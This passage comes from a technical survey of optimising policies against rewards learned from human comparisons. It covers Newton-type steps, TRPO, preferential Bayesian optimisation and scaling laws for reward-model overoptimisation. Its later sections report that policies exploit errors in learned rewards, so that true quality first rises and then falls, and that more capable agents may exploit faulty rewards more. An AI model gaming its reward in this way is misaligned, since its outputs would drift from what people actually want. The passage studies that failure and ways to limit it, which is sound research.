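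Nesterov and Polyak's cubic method has better guarantees than gradient ascent. After k steps, the smallest gradient found so far is at most proportional to k^(−2/3), compared with k^(−1/2) for a gradient method. Reducing that bound a hundredfold takes 1,000 times as many steps with the cubic method and 10,000 times as many with the gradient method. The points the cubic method converges to have no upward curvature, which excludes ordinary saddles. It can still stop at a point like zero on the curve x³, where the slope and curvature are both zero but the function continues to rise. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (2016) addresses such cases.

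Cartis, Gould and Toint (2009), in *Adaptive cubic regularisation methods for unconstrained optimization. Part I*, trace one version of the idea to an unpublished report that Griewank wrote in 1981, before the theorem was proved. Finding the step takes the same work as in a trust-region method. Carmon and Duchi (2016), in *Gradient Descent Efficiently Finds the Cubic-Regularized Non-Convex Newton Step*, showed that plain gradient descent can find it in a number of iterations that grows at most logarithmically with the number of variables.

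None of this protects against a wrong r̂. In the running example, r̂ and J both have constant curvature, so M = 0 is a correct limit for either function, which makes the step 10 again. M accounts for changes in curvature along the step, but the curvature of r̂ is already wrong at the start.

Nesterov and Polyak also allow for an unknown M, by searching for a value at which the measured gain is at least as large as the expression above. This helps if people measure the gain in J. Starting at M = 0.1 and doubling, the engineers would try x = 3.6, 2.7, 2, 1.5 and 1.1, and accept the last, where J is 0.78. They would reject the true optimum on the way, because its gain of 1 is less than the predicted 1.27. As with trust regions, the protection comes from the human measurements, and one cautious step takes five trials.

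### Newton steps from human comparisons

Until recently nobody seems to have taken a Newton step using curvature estimated from comparisons. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, believe their method PrefSQP is the first. With d variables, each round has four stages:

1. Compare the current point with d random points near it.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, to all the answers so far, and read off its average gradient and Hessian.
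3. Change any curvature that has the wrong sign, so that the model has a peak, and calculate the Newton direction.
4. Choose how far to go along that direction, from nothing up to the full Newton step.

The method therefore includes two of the standard repairs. Menn and colleagues showed that the same approximation error in the fit affects both the gradient and the Hessian, and that the Hessian can be more sensitive to it. They treated the Hessian's usefulness as a question for experiments.

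In those experiments, PrefSQP consistently beat a similar method that used only gradients, on standard test functions with between 6 and 64 variables. With 64 variables it had about 640 comparisons, but a full quadratic has 2,145 coefficients, so most of the curvature must have come from the assumption that the function is smooth in a particular way, which evidently suited the test functions. The preferences were simulated with random noise but no consistent mistakes, so the result shows that estimated curvature can help when the judge is right on average. Menn and colleagues also found that purely local methods were less reliable without a good starting point.

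*Compression Trinity* calls exact second-order methods intractable for language models because the Hessian is too large. Recent work on preference training mostly avoids computing exact second derivatives. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives an update containing the second derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities and replaces it with an approximation, while *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids second derivatives by design. According to *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025), poor curvature estimates cause instability, so large-scale optimisers such as AdaHessian and Sophia average their estimates over time.

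### Curvature of the KL divergence: natural gradient and TRPO

Some well-known methods for training policies look like Newton's method but use a different curvature. For a small change s in a policy's parameters, the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one is approximately

KL ≈ ½ s·Fs,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the Hessian of the KL divergence. It measures how quickly the policy's behaviour changes as its parameters change. The *natural policy gradient* moves in the direction F⁻¹g, which gives the largest predicted increase in reward for a given change in behaviour.

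F has two advantages over the Hessian of the reward. It depends only on the policy, so a computer can estimate it as accurately as needed without human answers, and it never has the wrong sign. But F contains no information about where the reward levels off.

The earlier example of a policy that chooses between two replies shows the benefit. Its gradient was p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the probability of the better reply and Δ is that reply's lead in r̂. F is p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is Δ. With p = 0.001 and Δ = 2, it is 2 instead of 0.002. In theory, the flat landscape no longer slows the ascent. In practice, the program has to estimate g from samples, and it would sample the better reply only about once in a thousand tries.

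*Trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced, turns this into a rule for step length. They start from an estimate L of the new policy's average reward, calculated from the old policy's experience. L has the right value and gradient at the old policy, so a small enough step that improves L also improves the actual average, but this leaves open how small. Their answer is the bound

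average reward of new policy ≥ L − C × (largest KL divergence in any situation).

The constant C is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the most by which any single action can be better or worse than the policy's average, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With γ = 0.99, C is nearly 40,000 times ε, so steps that satisfy the bound would be tiny. Schulman and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and maximised L subject to a limit of 0.01 on the average KL divergence. They find the direction from products of F with vectors, then search along it for a step that satisfies the limit. This takes little more computation than the gradient alone.

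In tests on simulated robots, TRPO learned to balance a pole, swim, hop and walk. A natural gradient method with a fixed penalty learned the two easier tasks but never hopped or walked forwards. The limit on KL was the main difference between the two methods, so this is good evidence for setting step length by how much the policy's behaviour changes. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that the policy usually improves at every such step, though the approximations mean this is not guaranteed. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the bound to train language models.

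The robots' rewards were formulas for forward speed and effort, so the algorithm optimised exactly what the researchers measured. With a learned reward, the bound applies only to the average of r̂. Suppose the policy in the running example draws its setting from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and TRPO moves the centre. A KL limit of 0.01 allows steps of 0.14. Ignoring the edges of the range, the centre passes the true optimum at the 15th step and reaches x = 10 at the 71st. Every step is within the limit, but by then the divergence from the original policy is 50, because KL grows with the square of the distance. A limit on each step therefore can't replace a KL term that ties the policy to a fixed reference.

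### Curvature in fitting the reward

Engineers can also use second derivatives to fit r̂, before anything moves. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) studies a full Gauss–Newton method, a close relative of Newton's, for language models. The curvature there belongs to the training loss. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, do something similar for reward models. Their r̂ is a weighted sum of 4,096 features that a language model computes for each reply, and the Hessian describes how the logistic loss changes with the weights. For one answer it is

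p(1 − p) zzᵀ,

where z is the difference between the two replies' features and p is the predicted chance that the first wins. Adding these matrices up over the answers gives a record of which directions the comparisons have covered. The program uses the total to update the weights after each new answer without going back over the old ones.

This curvature is much safer to divide by because it comes from a known formula and cannot have the wrong sign. Where the answers provide little information, a small added constant keeps the update from becoming too large. In theory, the same matrix can also be used to choose the next question, by finding the one whose z lies in the direction the earlier answers covered least. Li and colleagues found that too computationally demanding for large models, so their program samples several replies and asks about the ones with the highest and lowest predicted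 rewards.

With 6,400 selected comparisons and a Llama model, their method predicted 70.4% of held-out preferences correctly after 1,489 seconds of training. The standard method with active selection reached 69.8% in 4,982 seconds. With a Qwen model, the accuracies were 67.1% and 67.3%, and the time saving was similar. The method mainly saves computation. It doesn't use the Hessian to decide how far the policy should move, and a better-fitted r̂ can still have the wrong curvature where no comparisons were made.

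## The case for modelling uncertainty: Bayesian optimisation

Gradient ascent and Newton's method both treat the fitted r̂ as the only function that could have produced people's answers. In the running example, people compared settings between x = 0 and x = 1, and their answers fit many functions. Some rise all the way to x = 10, and others, like J, fall after x = 2. Bayesian optimisation keeps all the candidates, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities after every answer.

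This is most useful when answers are scarce, because engineers can choose each question for how much its answer is likely to change the probabilities. High uncertainty at x = 10 is a reason to compare it with x = 2, which would have exposed the error in r̂. Uncertainty can also lead the search away from a local optimum, since a setting far from any that people have judged might be better than the best one known. If showing people an option is harmless, asking about x = 10 takes only one answer and doesn't require anyone to adopt that setting.

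### Gaussian processes

The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Engineers specify it with a prior mean, which is the expected value before any data, and a *kernel*, which gives the covariance between the values at two points. The squared-exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = v × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

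Here v is the prior variance and ℓ is the *length scale*, which sets how quickly the correlation between the values at two points falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

Suppose the engineers have exact values y at some points. Let K be the table of covariances between those points, and k(x) the list of covariances between them and a new point x. With a prior mean of zero, the value at x has a normal distribution with

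mean m(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y and variance s(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The variance starts at its prior level and falls as x correlates more strongly with the data. Observation noise adds its variance to the diagonal of K.

In the running example, suppose the engineers somehow know that J is 0 at x = 0 and 0.75 at x = 1, and set v and ℓ to 1. The formula for the mean becomes

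m(x) = −0.72 k(x, 0) + 1.19 k(x, 1),

which is 0.62 at x = 2. The standard deviation there is 0.74. At x = 10 both covariances are practically zero, so the mean and standard deviation return to their prior values of 0 and 1.

### Rules for choosing the next trial

An acquisition function uses the mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) to choose which setting to try next. The *upper confidence bound* scores each setting by m(x) + βs(x), where a larger β gives more exploration. With β = 2, a setting can score well because it is probably good or because little is known about it.

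*Expected improvement* is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best value so far, b, counting a worse result as zero:

EI(x) = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (m − b)/s,

and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Mockus proposed this rule in the 1970s, and it is still among the most common.

| Setting x | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Expected improvement | True J |
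|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2.10 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 2.21 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 2.13 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −15 |

The upper confidence bound is highest near x = 2.5, where J is 0.94. Expected improvement is highest very close to the true optimum at x = 2. Both points are good next trials, though partly by luck, because a length scale of 1 suits this part of J.

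*Thompson sampling* draws one function at random from the distribution and tries the point where that function is highest. A point's chance of being chosen therefore equals its probability, under the model, of being the best. In this example the drawn function will often peak beyond x = 3, where J averages about −5, because the model's uncertainty is high across that whole region.

The upper confidence bound rule soon tries the same region. After a trial at x = 2.5, it picks x = 4, where J is 0. The highest remaining bound is then at x = 10, the setting furthest from the data, and the third trial scores −15. The model's 95% interval for J(10) had been about −2 to 2. No observation was near enough to affect this range, so it came entirely from the prior, which was badly wrong.

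The same behaviour would be valuable if J had a second, taller peak at x = 8, which gradient ascent would have missed by staying at x = 2. Any setting more than about two length scales from all the data has an upper confidence bound close to 2, above the value of 1 at the first peak. The rule therefore keeps choosing settings in the gaps, and in one dimension it covers the range in only a few trials.

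### Choosing pairs for people to compare

People can't report values such as J(1) = 0.75, so Bayesian optimisation has to learn from their choices instead. González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, fit a Gaussian process to the difference in value between two options and pass it through the logistic function to get the probability that one beats the other in a comparison, which they call a duel. An option's score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In the running example, x = 2 would win about 81% of such duels, x = 0 about 69% and x = 10 about 2%. The option with the highest score also has the highest J.

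González and colleagues choose questions by measuring the uncertainty about the probability that one option beats another. This uncertainty shrinks as answers accumulate. They point out that asking the question with the least predictable answer can waste answers. For example, people will always split evenly between x = 1.5 and x = 2.5, which have equal values, so the answer stays unpredictable even after a thousand repetitions, when there is nothing left to learn. One rule in their paper, duelling Thompson sampling, draws a function at random, takes the option that scores best under it, and pairs that option with the opponent against which its probability of winning is most uncertain.

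A rule borrowed from ordinary Bayesian optimisation can fail. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) proved in *qEUBO* that, on some problems, the regret of the final recommendation under expected improvement never falls below some positive amount, however many questions people answer. Suppose option A is already known to be worth 0.5, and B and C are uncertain. Showing A again cannot improve on A, so expected improvement favours comparing B with C. But those answers only reveal which of B and C is better, not whether either beats A. This situation is common because there is often an existing product or policy whose value people know well.

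Their alternative scores a question by the expected value of the best option in it:

qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(J(x₁), …, J(x_q))].

Including a good, well-understood option now raises a question's score, so the rule readily compares that option with promising rivals. If the judge makes no mistakes, the highest-scoring question is also the best last question to ask. With Bradley–Terry noise and two options, the expected value of the final choice is at most 0.28 below what the best last question could achieve with a perfect judge. A loss of 0.28 would be large in the running example, where the largest possible gain is 1. Astudillo and colleagues also proved that, with a finite set of options and some conditions on the noise, the expected regret of the recommendation after n questions falls faster than 1/n.

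The simulations had four to seven variables and used 150 questions after an initial random batch. With two options per question, qEUBO beat the other rules on five of six problems. Showing four options instead of two reduced regret with fewer questions. On a problem that started with comparisons between one good option and many random ones, expected improvement stalled while qEUBO kept improving. Choosing a question took about 7 to 12 seconds on average, which is tolerable for someone waiting at a screen.

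The judges in those tests were simulated, including one built from 100 real comparisons of animated fire. Astudillo and colleagues cite a study in which people answered throughout, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2020), *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. A person wearing a robotic exoskeleton walked briefly with two gaits and said which was more comfortable. The program fitted a Gaussian process to the answers, used it to pick further gaits, and found settings that the wearers preferred. The method suits this problem because there are few settings, each trial takes physical effort and comfort has no formula. Only a few people took part, so the study is better evidence that the procedure works at all than that it needs fewer answers than the alternatives.

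### How quickly the regret can fall

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved a bound on the total regret after T comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

regret ≤ √(Γ(T) × T).

Γ(T) is the *maximum information gain*, the most that T well-chosen questions could reveal about the function under the chosen kernel:

Γ(T) = the largest possible value of ½ log det(I + K_T/λ),

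where K_T is the table of covariances between the questions and λ is a constant that plays the role of noise. If every question repeated the same one, this quantity would grow only like log T. If the questions were all independent, it would grow in proportion to T, and the bound would no longer guarantee any improvement in the average regret.

Γ depends on the kernel and the number of variables, d. For the squared-exponential kernel, it grows like a power of log T. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, with smoothness set by a parameter ν, and their Γ grows like T^(d/(2ν + d)). With ν = 2.5, halving the average regret in the bound takes about 5 times as many questions for one variable and about 1,000 times as many for 20 variables.

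The algorithm behind the bound works in rounds. Within each round, it repeatedly asks about the pair whose outcome probability is most uncertain. At the end of the round, it discards any option that would probably lose to some rival even on an optimistic estimate. With 1,000 questions, the four rounds contain 32, 179, 424 and 365 questions. When one option is far better than the other, nearly everyone gives the same answer, so each answer reveals little about the size of the gap. Earlier bounds include a large penalty factor for this, which exceeds 22,000 if values range from −5 to 5. This bound avoids the penalty because the later rounds compare only options of similar value.

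The most surprising consequence is that the number of comparisons that suffices is of the same order as the number of scores. If scores are noisy, most of their digits are noise, so people would need to give many of them too, even though a score looks much more informative than a choice between two options. The two numbers could still differ by a large constant factor. Kayal and colleagues call their argument that the bound is tight informal, because the best known lower limit for scores assumes a different kind of noise. The proof requires a known kernel and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

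In an experiment with ratings of 275 restaurants from the review site Yelp, the new algorithm had lower average regret than an earlier one, after high regret during its initial exploration. The choices came from users' existing ratings, so no one answered the algorithm's questions directly.

### When the kernel is wrong

The bound assumes that the kernel is known, which is a serious assumption. In the running example, with a length scale of 0.5, the upper confidence bound would choose its first trial at about x = 1.7, where J is 0.98. With a length scale of 3, it would choose about x = 4.7, where J is −0.8. Two observations are too few to tell these length scales apart.

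Engineers usually refit the kernel as data arrive, which helps if the observations are informative but doesn't necessarily make the next trial more cautious. After the result of −15 at x = 10, a maximum-likelihood fit would raise the prior variance from 1 to about 45. Unexplored settings would then have upper confidence bounds above 13, and the next trial would be near x = 6.5, where J is −4. The higher variance makes very bad and very good results equally plausible, but the upper confidence bound reflects only the good ones.

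The type of kernel matters as well. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, tested standard Bayesian optimisation on eleven benchmarks. The squared-exponential kernel often did poorly, while Matérn kernels were consistently among the best methods. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) propose another remedy, gradually shortening the length scale during the search so that the model eventually allows for functions as rough as the true one. This protects against an overly smooth prior but requires more exploration. All these remedies still rely on J behaving somewhat similarly in different regions.

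### Many variables

For a long time the standard advice was to use Bayesian optimisation for up to about 20 variables. The difficulty with more variables is that points are farther apart. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random points is D/6, where D is the number of variables. With a length scale of 0.5, points at that distance have a correlation of 0.72 when D = 1 and 0.0003 when D = 24. With 24 variables, the prediction at almost every new point is therefore as uncertain as it would be with no data.

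Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, argued that the real obstacle was researchers' assumption that the function was just as wiggly in every direction however many directions there were, rather than the number of variables itself. If the length scale grows with √D, where D is the number of variables, it cancels the growth in distance between points and the correlations stay useful. With this change to the prior, an ordinary method was the best of those tested on several standard problems, including one that adjusts 6,392 numbers to make a simulated humanoid move. Hvarfner and colleagues accept that specialised methods will do better when those methods' assumptions are known to be true.

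The result held up, but its explanation was disputed. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) attributed much of the earlier failure to a numerical problem. With short initial length scales, the gradient used to fit the model vanishes, so the length scales stay at their starting values. Starting them at √D/10, without a special prior, gave results comparable to the best methods. They also presented evidence that success with around 1,000 variables comes from searching near the best points found so far and depends little on how well the model fits the whole function. Two popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favours long length scales, so some of the success may not carry over to harder problems.

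*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Gaussian process's flexible curves with a nearly linear model. A plain linear model always places the next trial on the edge of the permitted region, often in a corner. Mapping the settings onto a sphere prevented this, and the resulting method matched the best ones on problems with 60 to 6,392 variables. The humanoid problem had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, far too few to determine even a linear model with 6,393 coefficients. Flexible models generally predicted better than linear ones on randomly chosen points, but not on the points an optimiser visited, possibly because those points are close together and most smooth functions are nearly straight over short distances.

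In the latest comparison, *BO-Arena* (2026), Doumont, Christie and colleagues reimplemented six leading methods and ran them on six common problems with 1,000 evaluations each. They found no convincing evidence that any more complex method outperforms the plain Gaussian process with a scaled prior. Several papers claiming otherwise had used weak or incorrectly implemented versions of that Gaussian process. But a different method won by a wide margin on each of three synthetic problems, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of test. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) questions the usual practice of fitting a separate length scale to each variable when data are scarce.

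These are good reasons to drop the old limit of 20 variables when a computer or instrument can return a number for each trial, but they are much weaker evidence about human judgement. A thousand numerical evaluations can contain far more information than a thousand choices, and the simulations with preferences have mostly used few variables. A language model has billions of parameters, and researchers who want uncertainty estimates at that scale have used other tools, such as epistemic neural networks.

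### Keeping the search local

Local variants of Bayesian optimisation still model uncertainty but restrict where the next trial can be. The best known is TuRBO, which Eriksson and colleagues introduced in 2019. It searches within a trust region around the best point so far, expanding the region after a run of successes and shrinking it after a run of failures. Papenmeier and colleagues explain that, with many variables, TuRBO also changes only about 20 of them at a time, which keeps each trial close to a setting that already works.

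A simple limit of this kind would have prevented the trial at x = 10. Suppose the engineers maximise the upper confidence bound only over settings within 1 of the best so far. Starting from x = 1, they try x = 2, where J is 1, and then x = 3, where J is 0.75. If they halve the limit after that failure, the next trial must be between 1.5 and 2.5, where J is at least 0.94. However, the search would miss a taller peak at x = 8 unless someone restarted it nearby.

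Another variant uses the model of uncertainty to improve gradient ascent. The slope of a Gaussian process also has a normal distribution, with a computable mean and variance. In *Local Policy Search with Bayesian Optimization*, Müller, von Rohr and Trimpe (2021) choose trials that reduce the variance of the slope at the current point as much as possible, then take a step along the mean slope. If the prior variance is 1, the value at the current point is known and measurements elsewhere have a noise variance of 0.1, the most informative measurement is about 0.6 length scales away and removes 62% of the variance in the slope. Without noise, the best place to measure would be as close as possible. Comparison-based gradient methods face the same compromise over probe distance, but here the program can calculate it from the model.

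The value of a trust region depends on how success is measured. In *BO-Arena*, adding one to the plain Gaussian process made no difference on any of the six problems. One reason may be that expected improvement often stays close to the best point even without a trust region. Hvarfner and colleagues proved that when the observations are nearly independent under the model, expected improvement is highest at a point that correlates substantially with the best one. If the best value is one prior standard deviation above the mean, the correlation must be at least 0.54, which puts the next trial within about 1.1 length scales of the best point. But these benchmarks score each method by the best value it finds and ignore how bad the other trials were, so the trial at x = 10 in the running example counts against a method no more than any other. Where a bad trial does harm, a trust region limits how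 far the search can jump, and methods for safe exploration go further by trying to exclude harmful settings.

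## How far from its data a learned reward can be trusted

A full Newton step or a distant trial can make quick progress, but it is dangerous if r̂ is inaccurate that far from the options people have compared. Measuring how far r̂ stays accurate would take a very large number of human answers, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulations in which a large reward model replaces the human judge.

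### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called them the *gold* reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels, then optimised a language model against each one. They could compute the gold reward of any reply, so they could track it alongside r̂ throughout the optimisation.

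They compared two ways of optimising. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n replies to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest r̂. This leaves the model unchanged but shifts the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a relative of TRPO that takes many small policy gradient steps.

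With both methods the gold reward first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the curves

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between methods and between reward models. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly that gain declines. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

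| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward peaks at | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward is back at its starting value at | 2 times the peak's d | 2.7 times the peak's d |

In the running example, the true objective follows the best-of-n curve exactly if we again ignore the edges of the range. When the normally distributed policy from the TRPO example has its centre at x, its KL divergence from the start is x²/2, so x = √2 d, and the average of J changes by d(√2 − d/2). This is the best-of-n curve with α = √2 and β = 1/2, which peaks at d = √2, or x = 2. The same calculation for r̂ gives the same α but a β of only 1/10, so the peak is at x = 10. Gao and colleagues also found a much smaller β when they fitted the curve to the learned reward's scores.

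The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for the very short moves that matter most for gradient ascent.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither reward. A safe KL limit for one method therefore can't be used to set the limit for the other. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when compared at equal values of r̂.

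Random noise in r̂ can't explain the fall. If r̂ equals J plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions, each increase of 1 in r̂ brings an average increase in J of

Var(J) / (Var(J) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, the optimiser achieves half the improvement that r̂ predicts, but J never falls. J can fall only if the error in r̂ grows as the policy moves away from the data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, r̂ may favour length even where extra length no longer helps.

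### More data and larger reward models

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, whatever their size. Guessing gives a prediction loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Above that threshold of about 2,000, more data and larger reward models both raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. The effect of model size followed a smooth trend, but they found no equally clean formula for the effect of data.

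Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the greatest possible gain is roughly

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log M),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across replies. The argument treats the rewards of different replies as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and reveal nothing about the others, and the best of 2M such draws lies about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. In this model the policy has no use for a K much larger than log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more units of KL.

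The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each reward model, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. When the labels had no noise, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth is slow either way, with √(log M) rising by only 40% from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The assumption of independent rewards is unrealistic, since reward models learn from one reply about similar ones, and the researchers neither used human labels nor trained a policy.

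Accuracy on existing comparisons is a poor guide to how far from its data r̂ can be trusted. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes on Reddit. On stories written by people, judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. But story-writing policies trained with the direct judges reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

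Some falls were large. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501 by the last measurement. These ratings are calculated from wins and losses, like chess ratings. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. The gold judge answered directly, which may have favoured judges that did the same, and a different judge preferred the stories produced with those judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a judge's accuracy and usefulness can diverge, but it provides little evidence about which stories people would like.

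The effect of the policy's size is unclear. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With the reasoning judge of Raychev and colleagues, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked after about 130 steps and one with 4 billion after about 320. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier findings that more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, but that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. A step limit tuned on a small policy may therefore not suit a larger one.

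### What a KL penalty changes

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty, so that the policy maximises

average r̂ − λ × KL divergence from the original policy.

In the running example, with the same normal distribution as before, the best policy has its centre at x = 1/(0.1 + λ).

| Penalty strength λ | Centre of the policy | J at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −1.25 |
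| 0 | 10 | −15 |

The penalty sets how far the policy goes, and its strength is as hard to choose as the damping of a Newton step.

Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher r̂ than policies trained without one, but their gold reward was no higher. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

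A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths between 0.002 and 0.1, and the weakest gave the highest gold rating. Among the runs with KL records, the rating peaked at 1,122 with the weakest penalty and 357 with the strongest. During the measured period, strong penalties mainly prevented real improvement. Longer training could change the ranking, because a weakly penalised policy has more room to overoptimise.

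Many training programs update the reference policy as they go, which weakens the protection. With a fixed r̂ and a penalty λ, the best policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(r̂/λ). If the program then makes the new policy the reference and repeats, it multiplies by the same factor again. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that k complete rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty of λ/k. In the running example, one round with λ = 0.4 puts the centre at the true optimum. Four rounds with the same λ put it at x = 5, where J is −1.25.

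Updating the reference can still be useful if r̂ stays accurate far enough from its data. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports tests in which resetting the reference in stages worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule designed to have the same best policy at every stage. The suggested explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a good region it has already found. If so, the policy's route matters as well as how far it moves, and small steps have an advantage over a single long one.

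### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Instead of limiting how far the policy goes, engineers can extend the region in which r̂ is accurate by retraining it on new answers between rounds. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, then dividing a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold reward by

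βd log k.

Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The loss caused by random noise in r̂ does not shrink. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and retraining on new answers would probably change α and β.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and a simulated judge with 7 billion parameters chose between them. The researchers then trained a new, small reward model (70 or 160 million parameters) and optimised a policy with 410 million parameters for 6,000 steps. They ran almost every version eight times, with different random seeds.

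Retraining brought r̂ closer to the gold reward over the rounds on the replies the policy was producing, and the highest gold scores rose. Most versions gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, policies restarted from the original model each round stayed above zero even at high divergences.

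Training each reward model on the answers from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round this meant four times as much data, which explains part of the advantage. Fresh answers also helped regardless of the amount of data, since reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first one.

These divergences are much larger than the formula of Aouad and colleagues would justify. Even with 4,000 comparisons, it gives a KL of only about 8, whereas Wolf and colleagues found good gold scores at KL values between 50 and 200. The results need not conflict, because the formula describes selection methods such as best-of-n, and reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently. A KL limit therefore means little unless the optimisation method is also stated.

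Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for each round:

- Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. It discards the previous round's policy but keeps what its outputs taught the reward model.
- Continuing from the latest policy was the worst. After overoptimising in the second round, these policies did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.
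- Starting from a mixture of the latest policy's parameters and its own starting parameters improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but could not rescue badly overoptimised runs.

This is a problem for plain gradient ascent, which always continues from the latest point. In the running example, a design that has gone to x = 3 can return to x = 2 once people have corrected r̂. But a language model that has overoptimised may give nearly the same reply every time, which leaves almost no gradient to follow even when the new r̂ is accurate. Engineers who retrain the reward should therefore keep earlier policies so that they can go back to one.

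### The angle between two rewards

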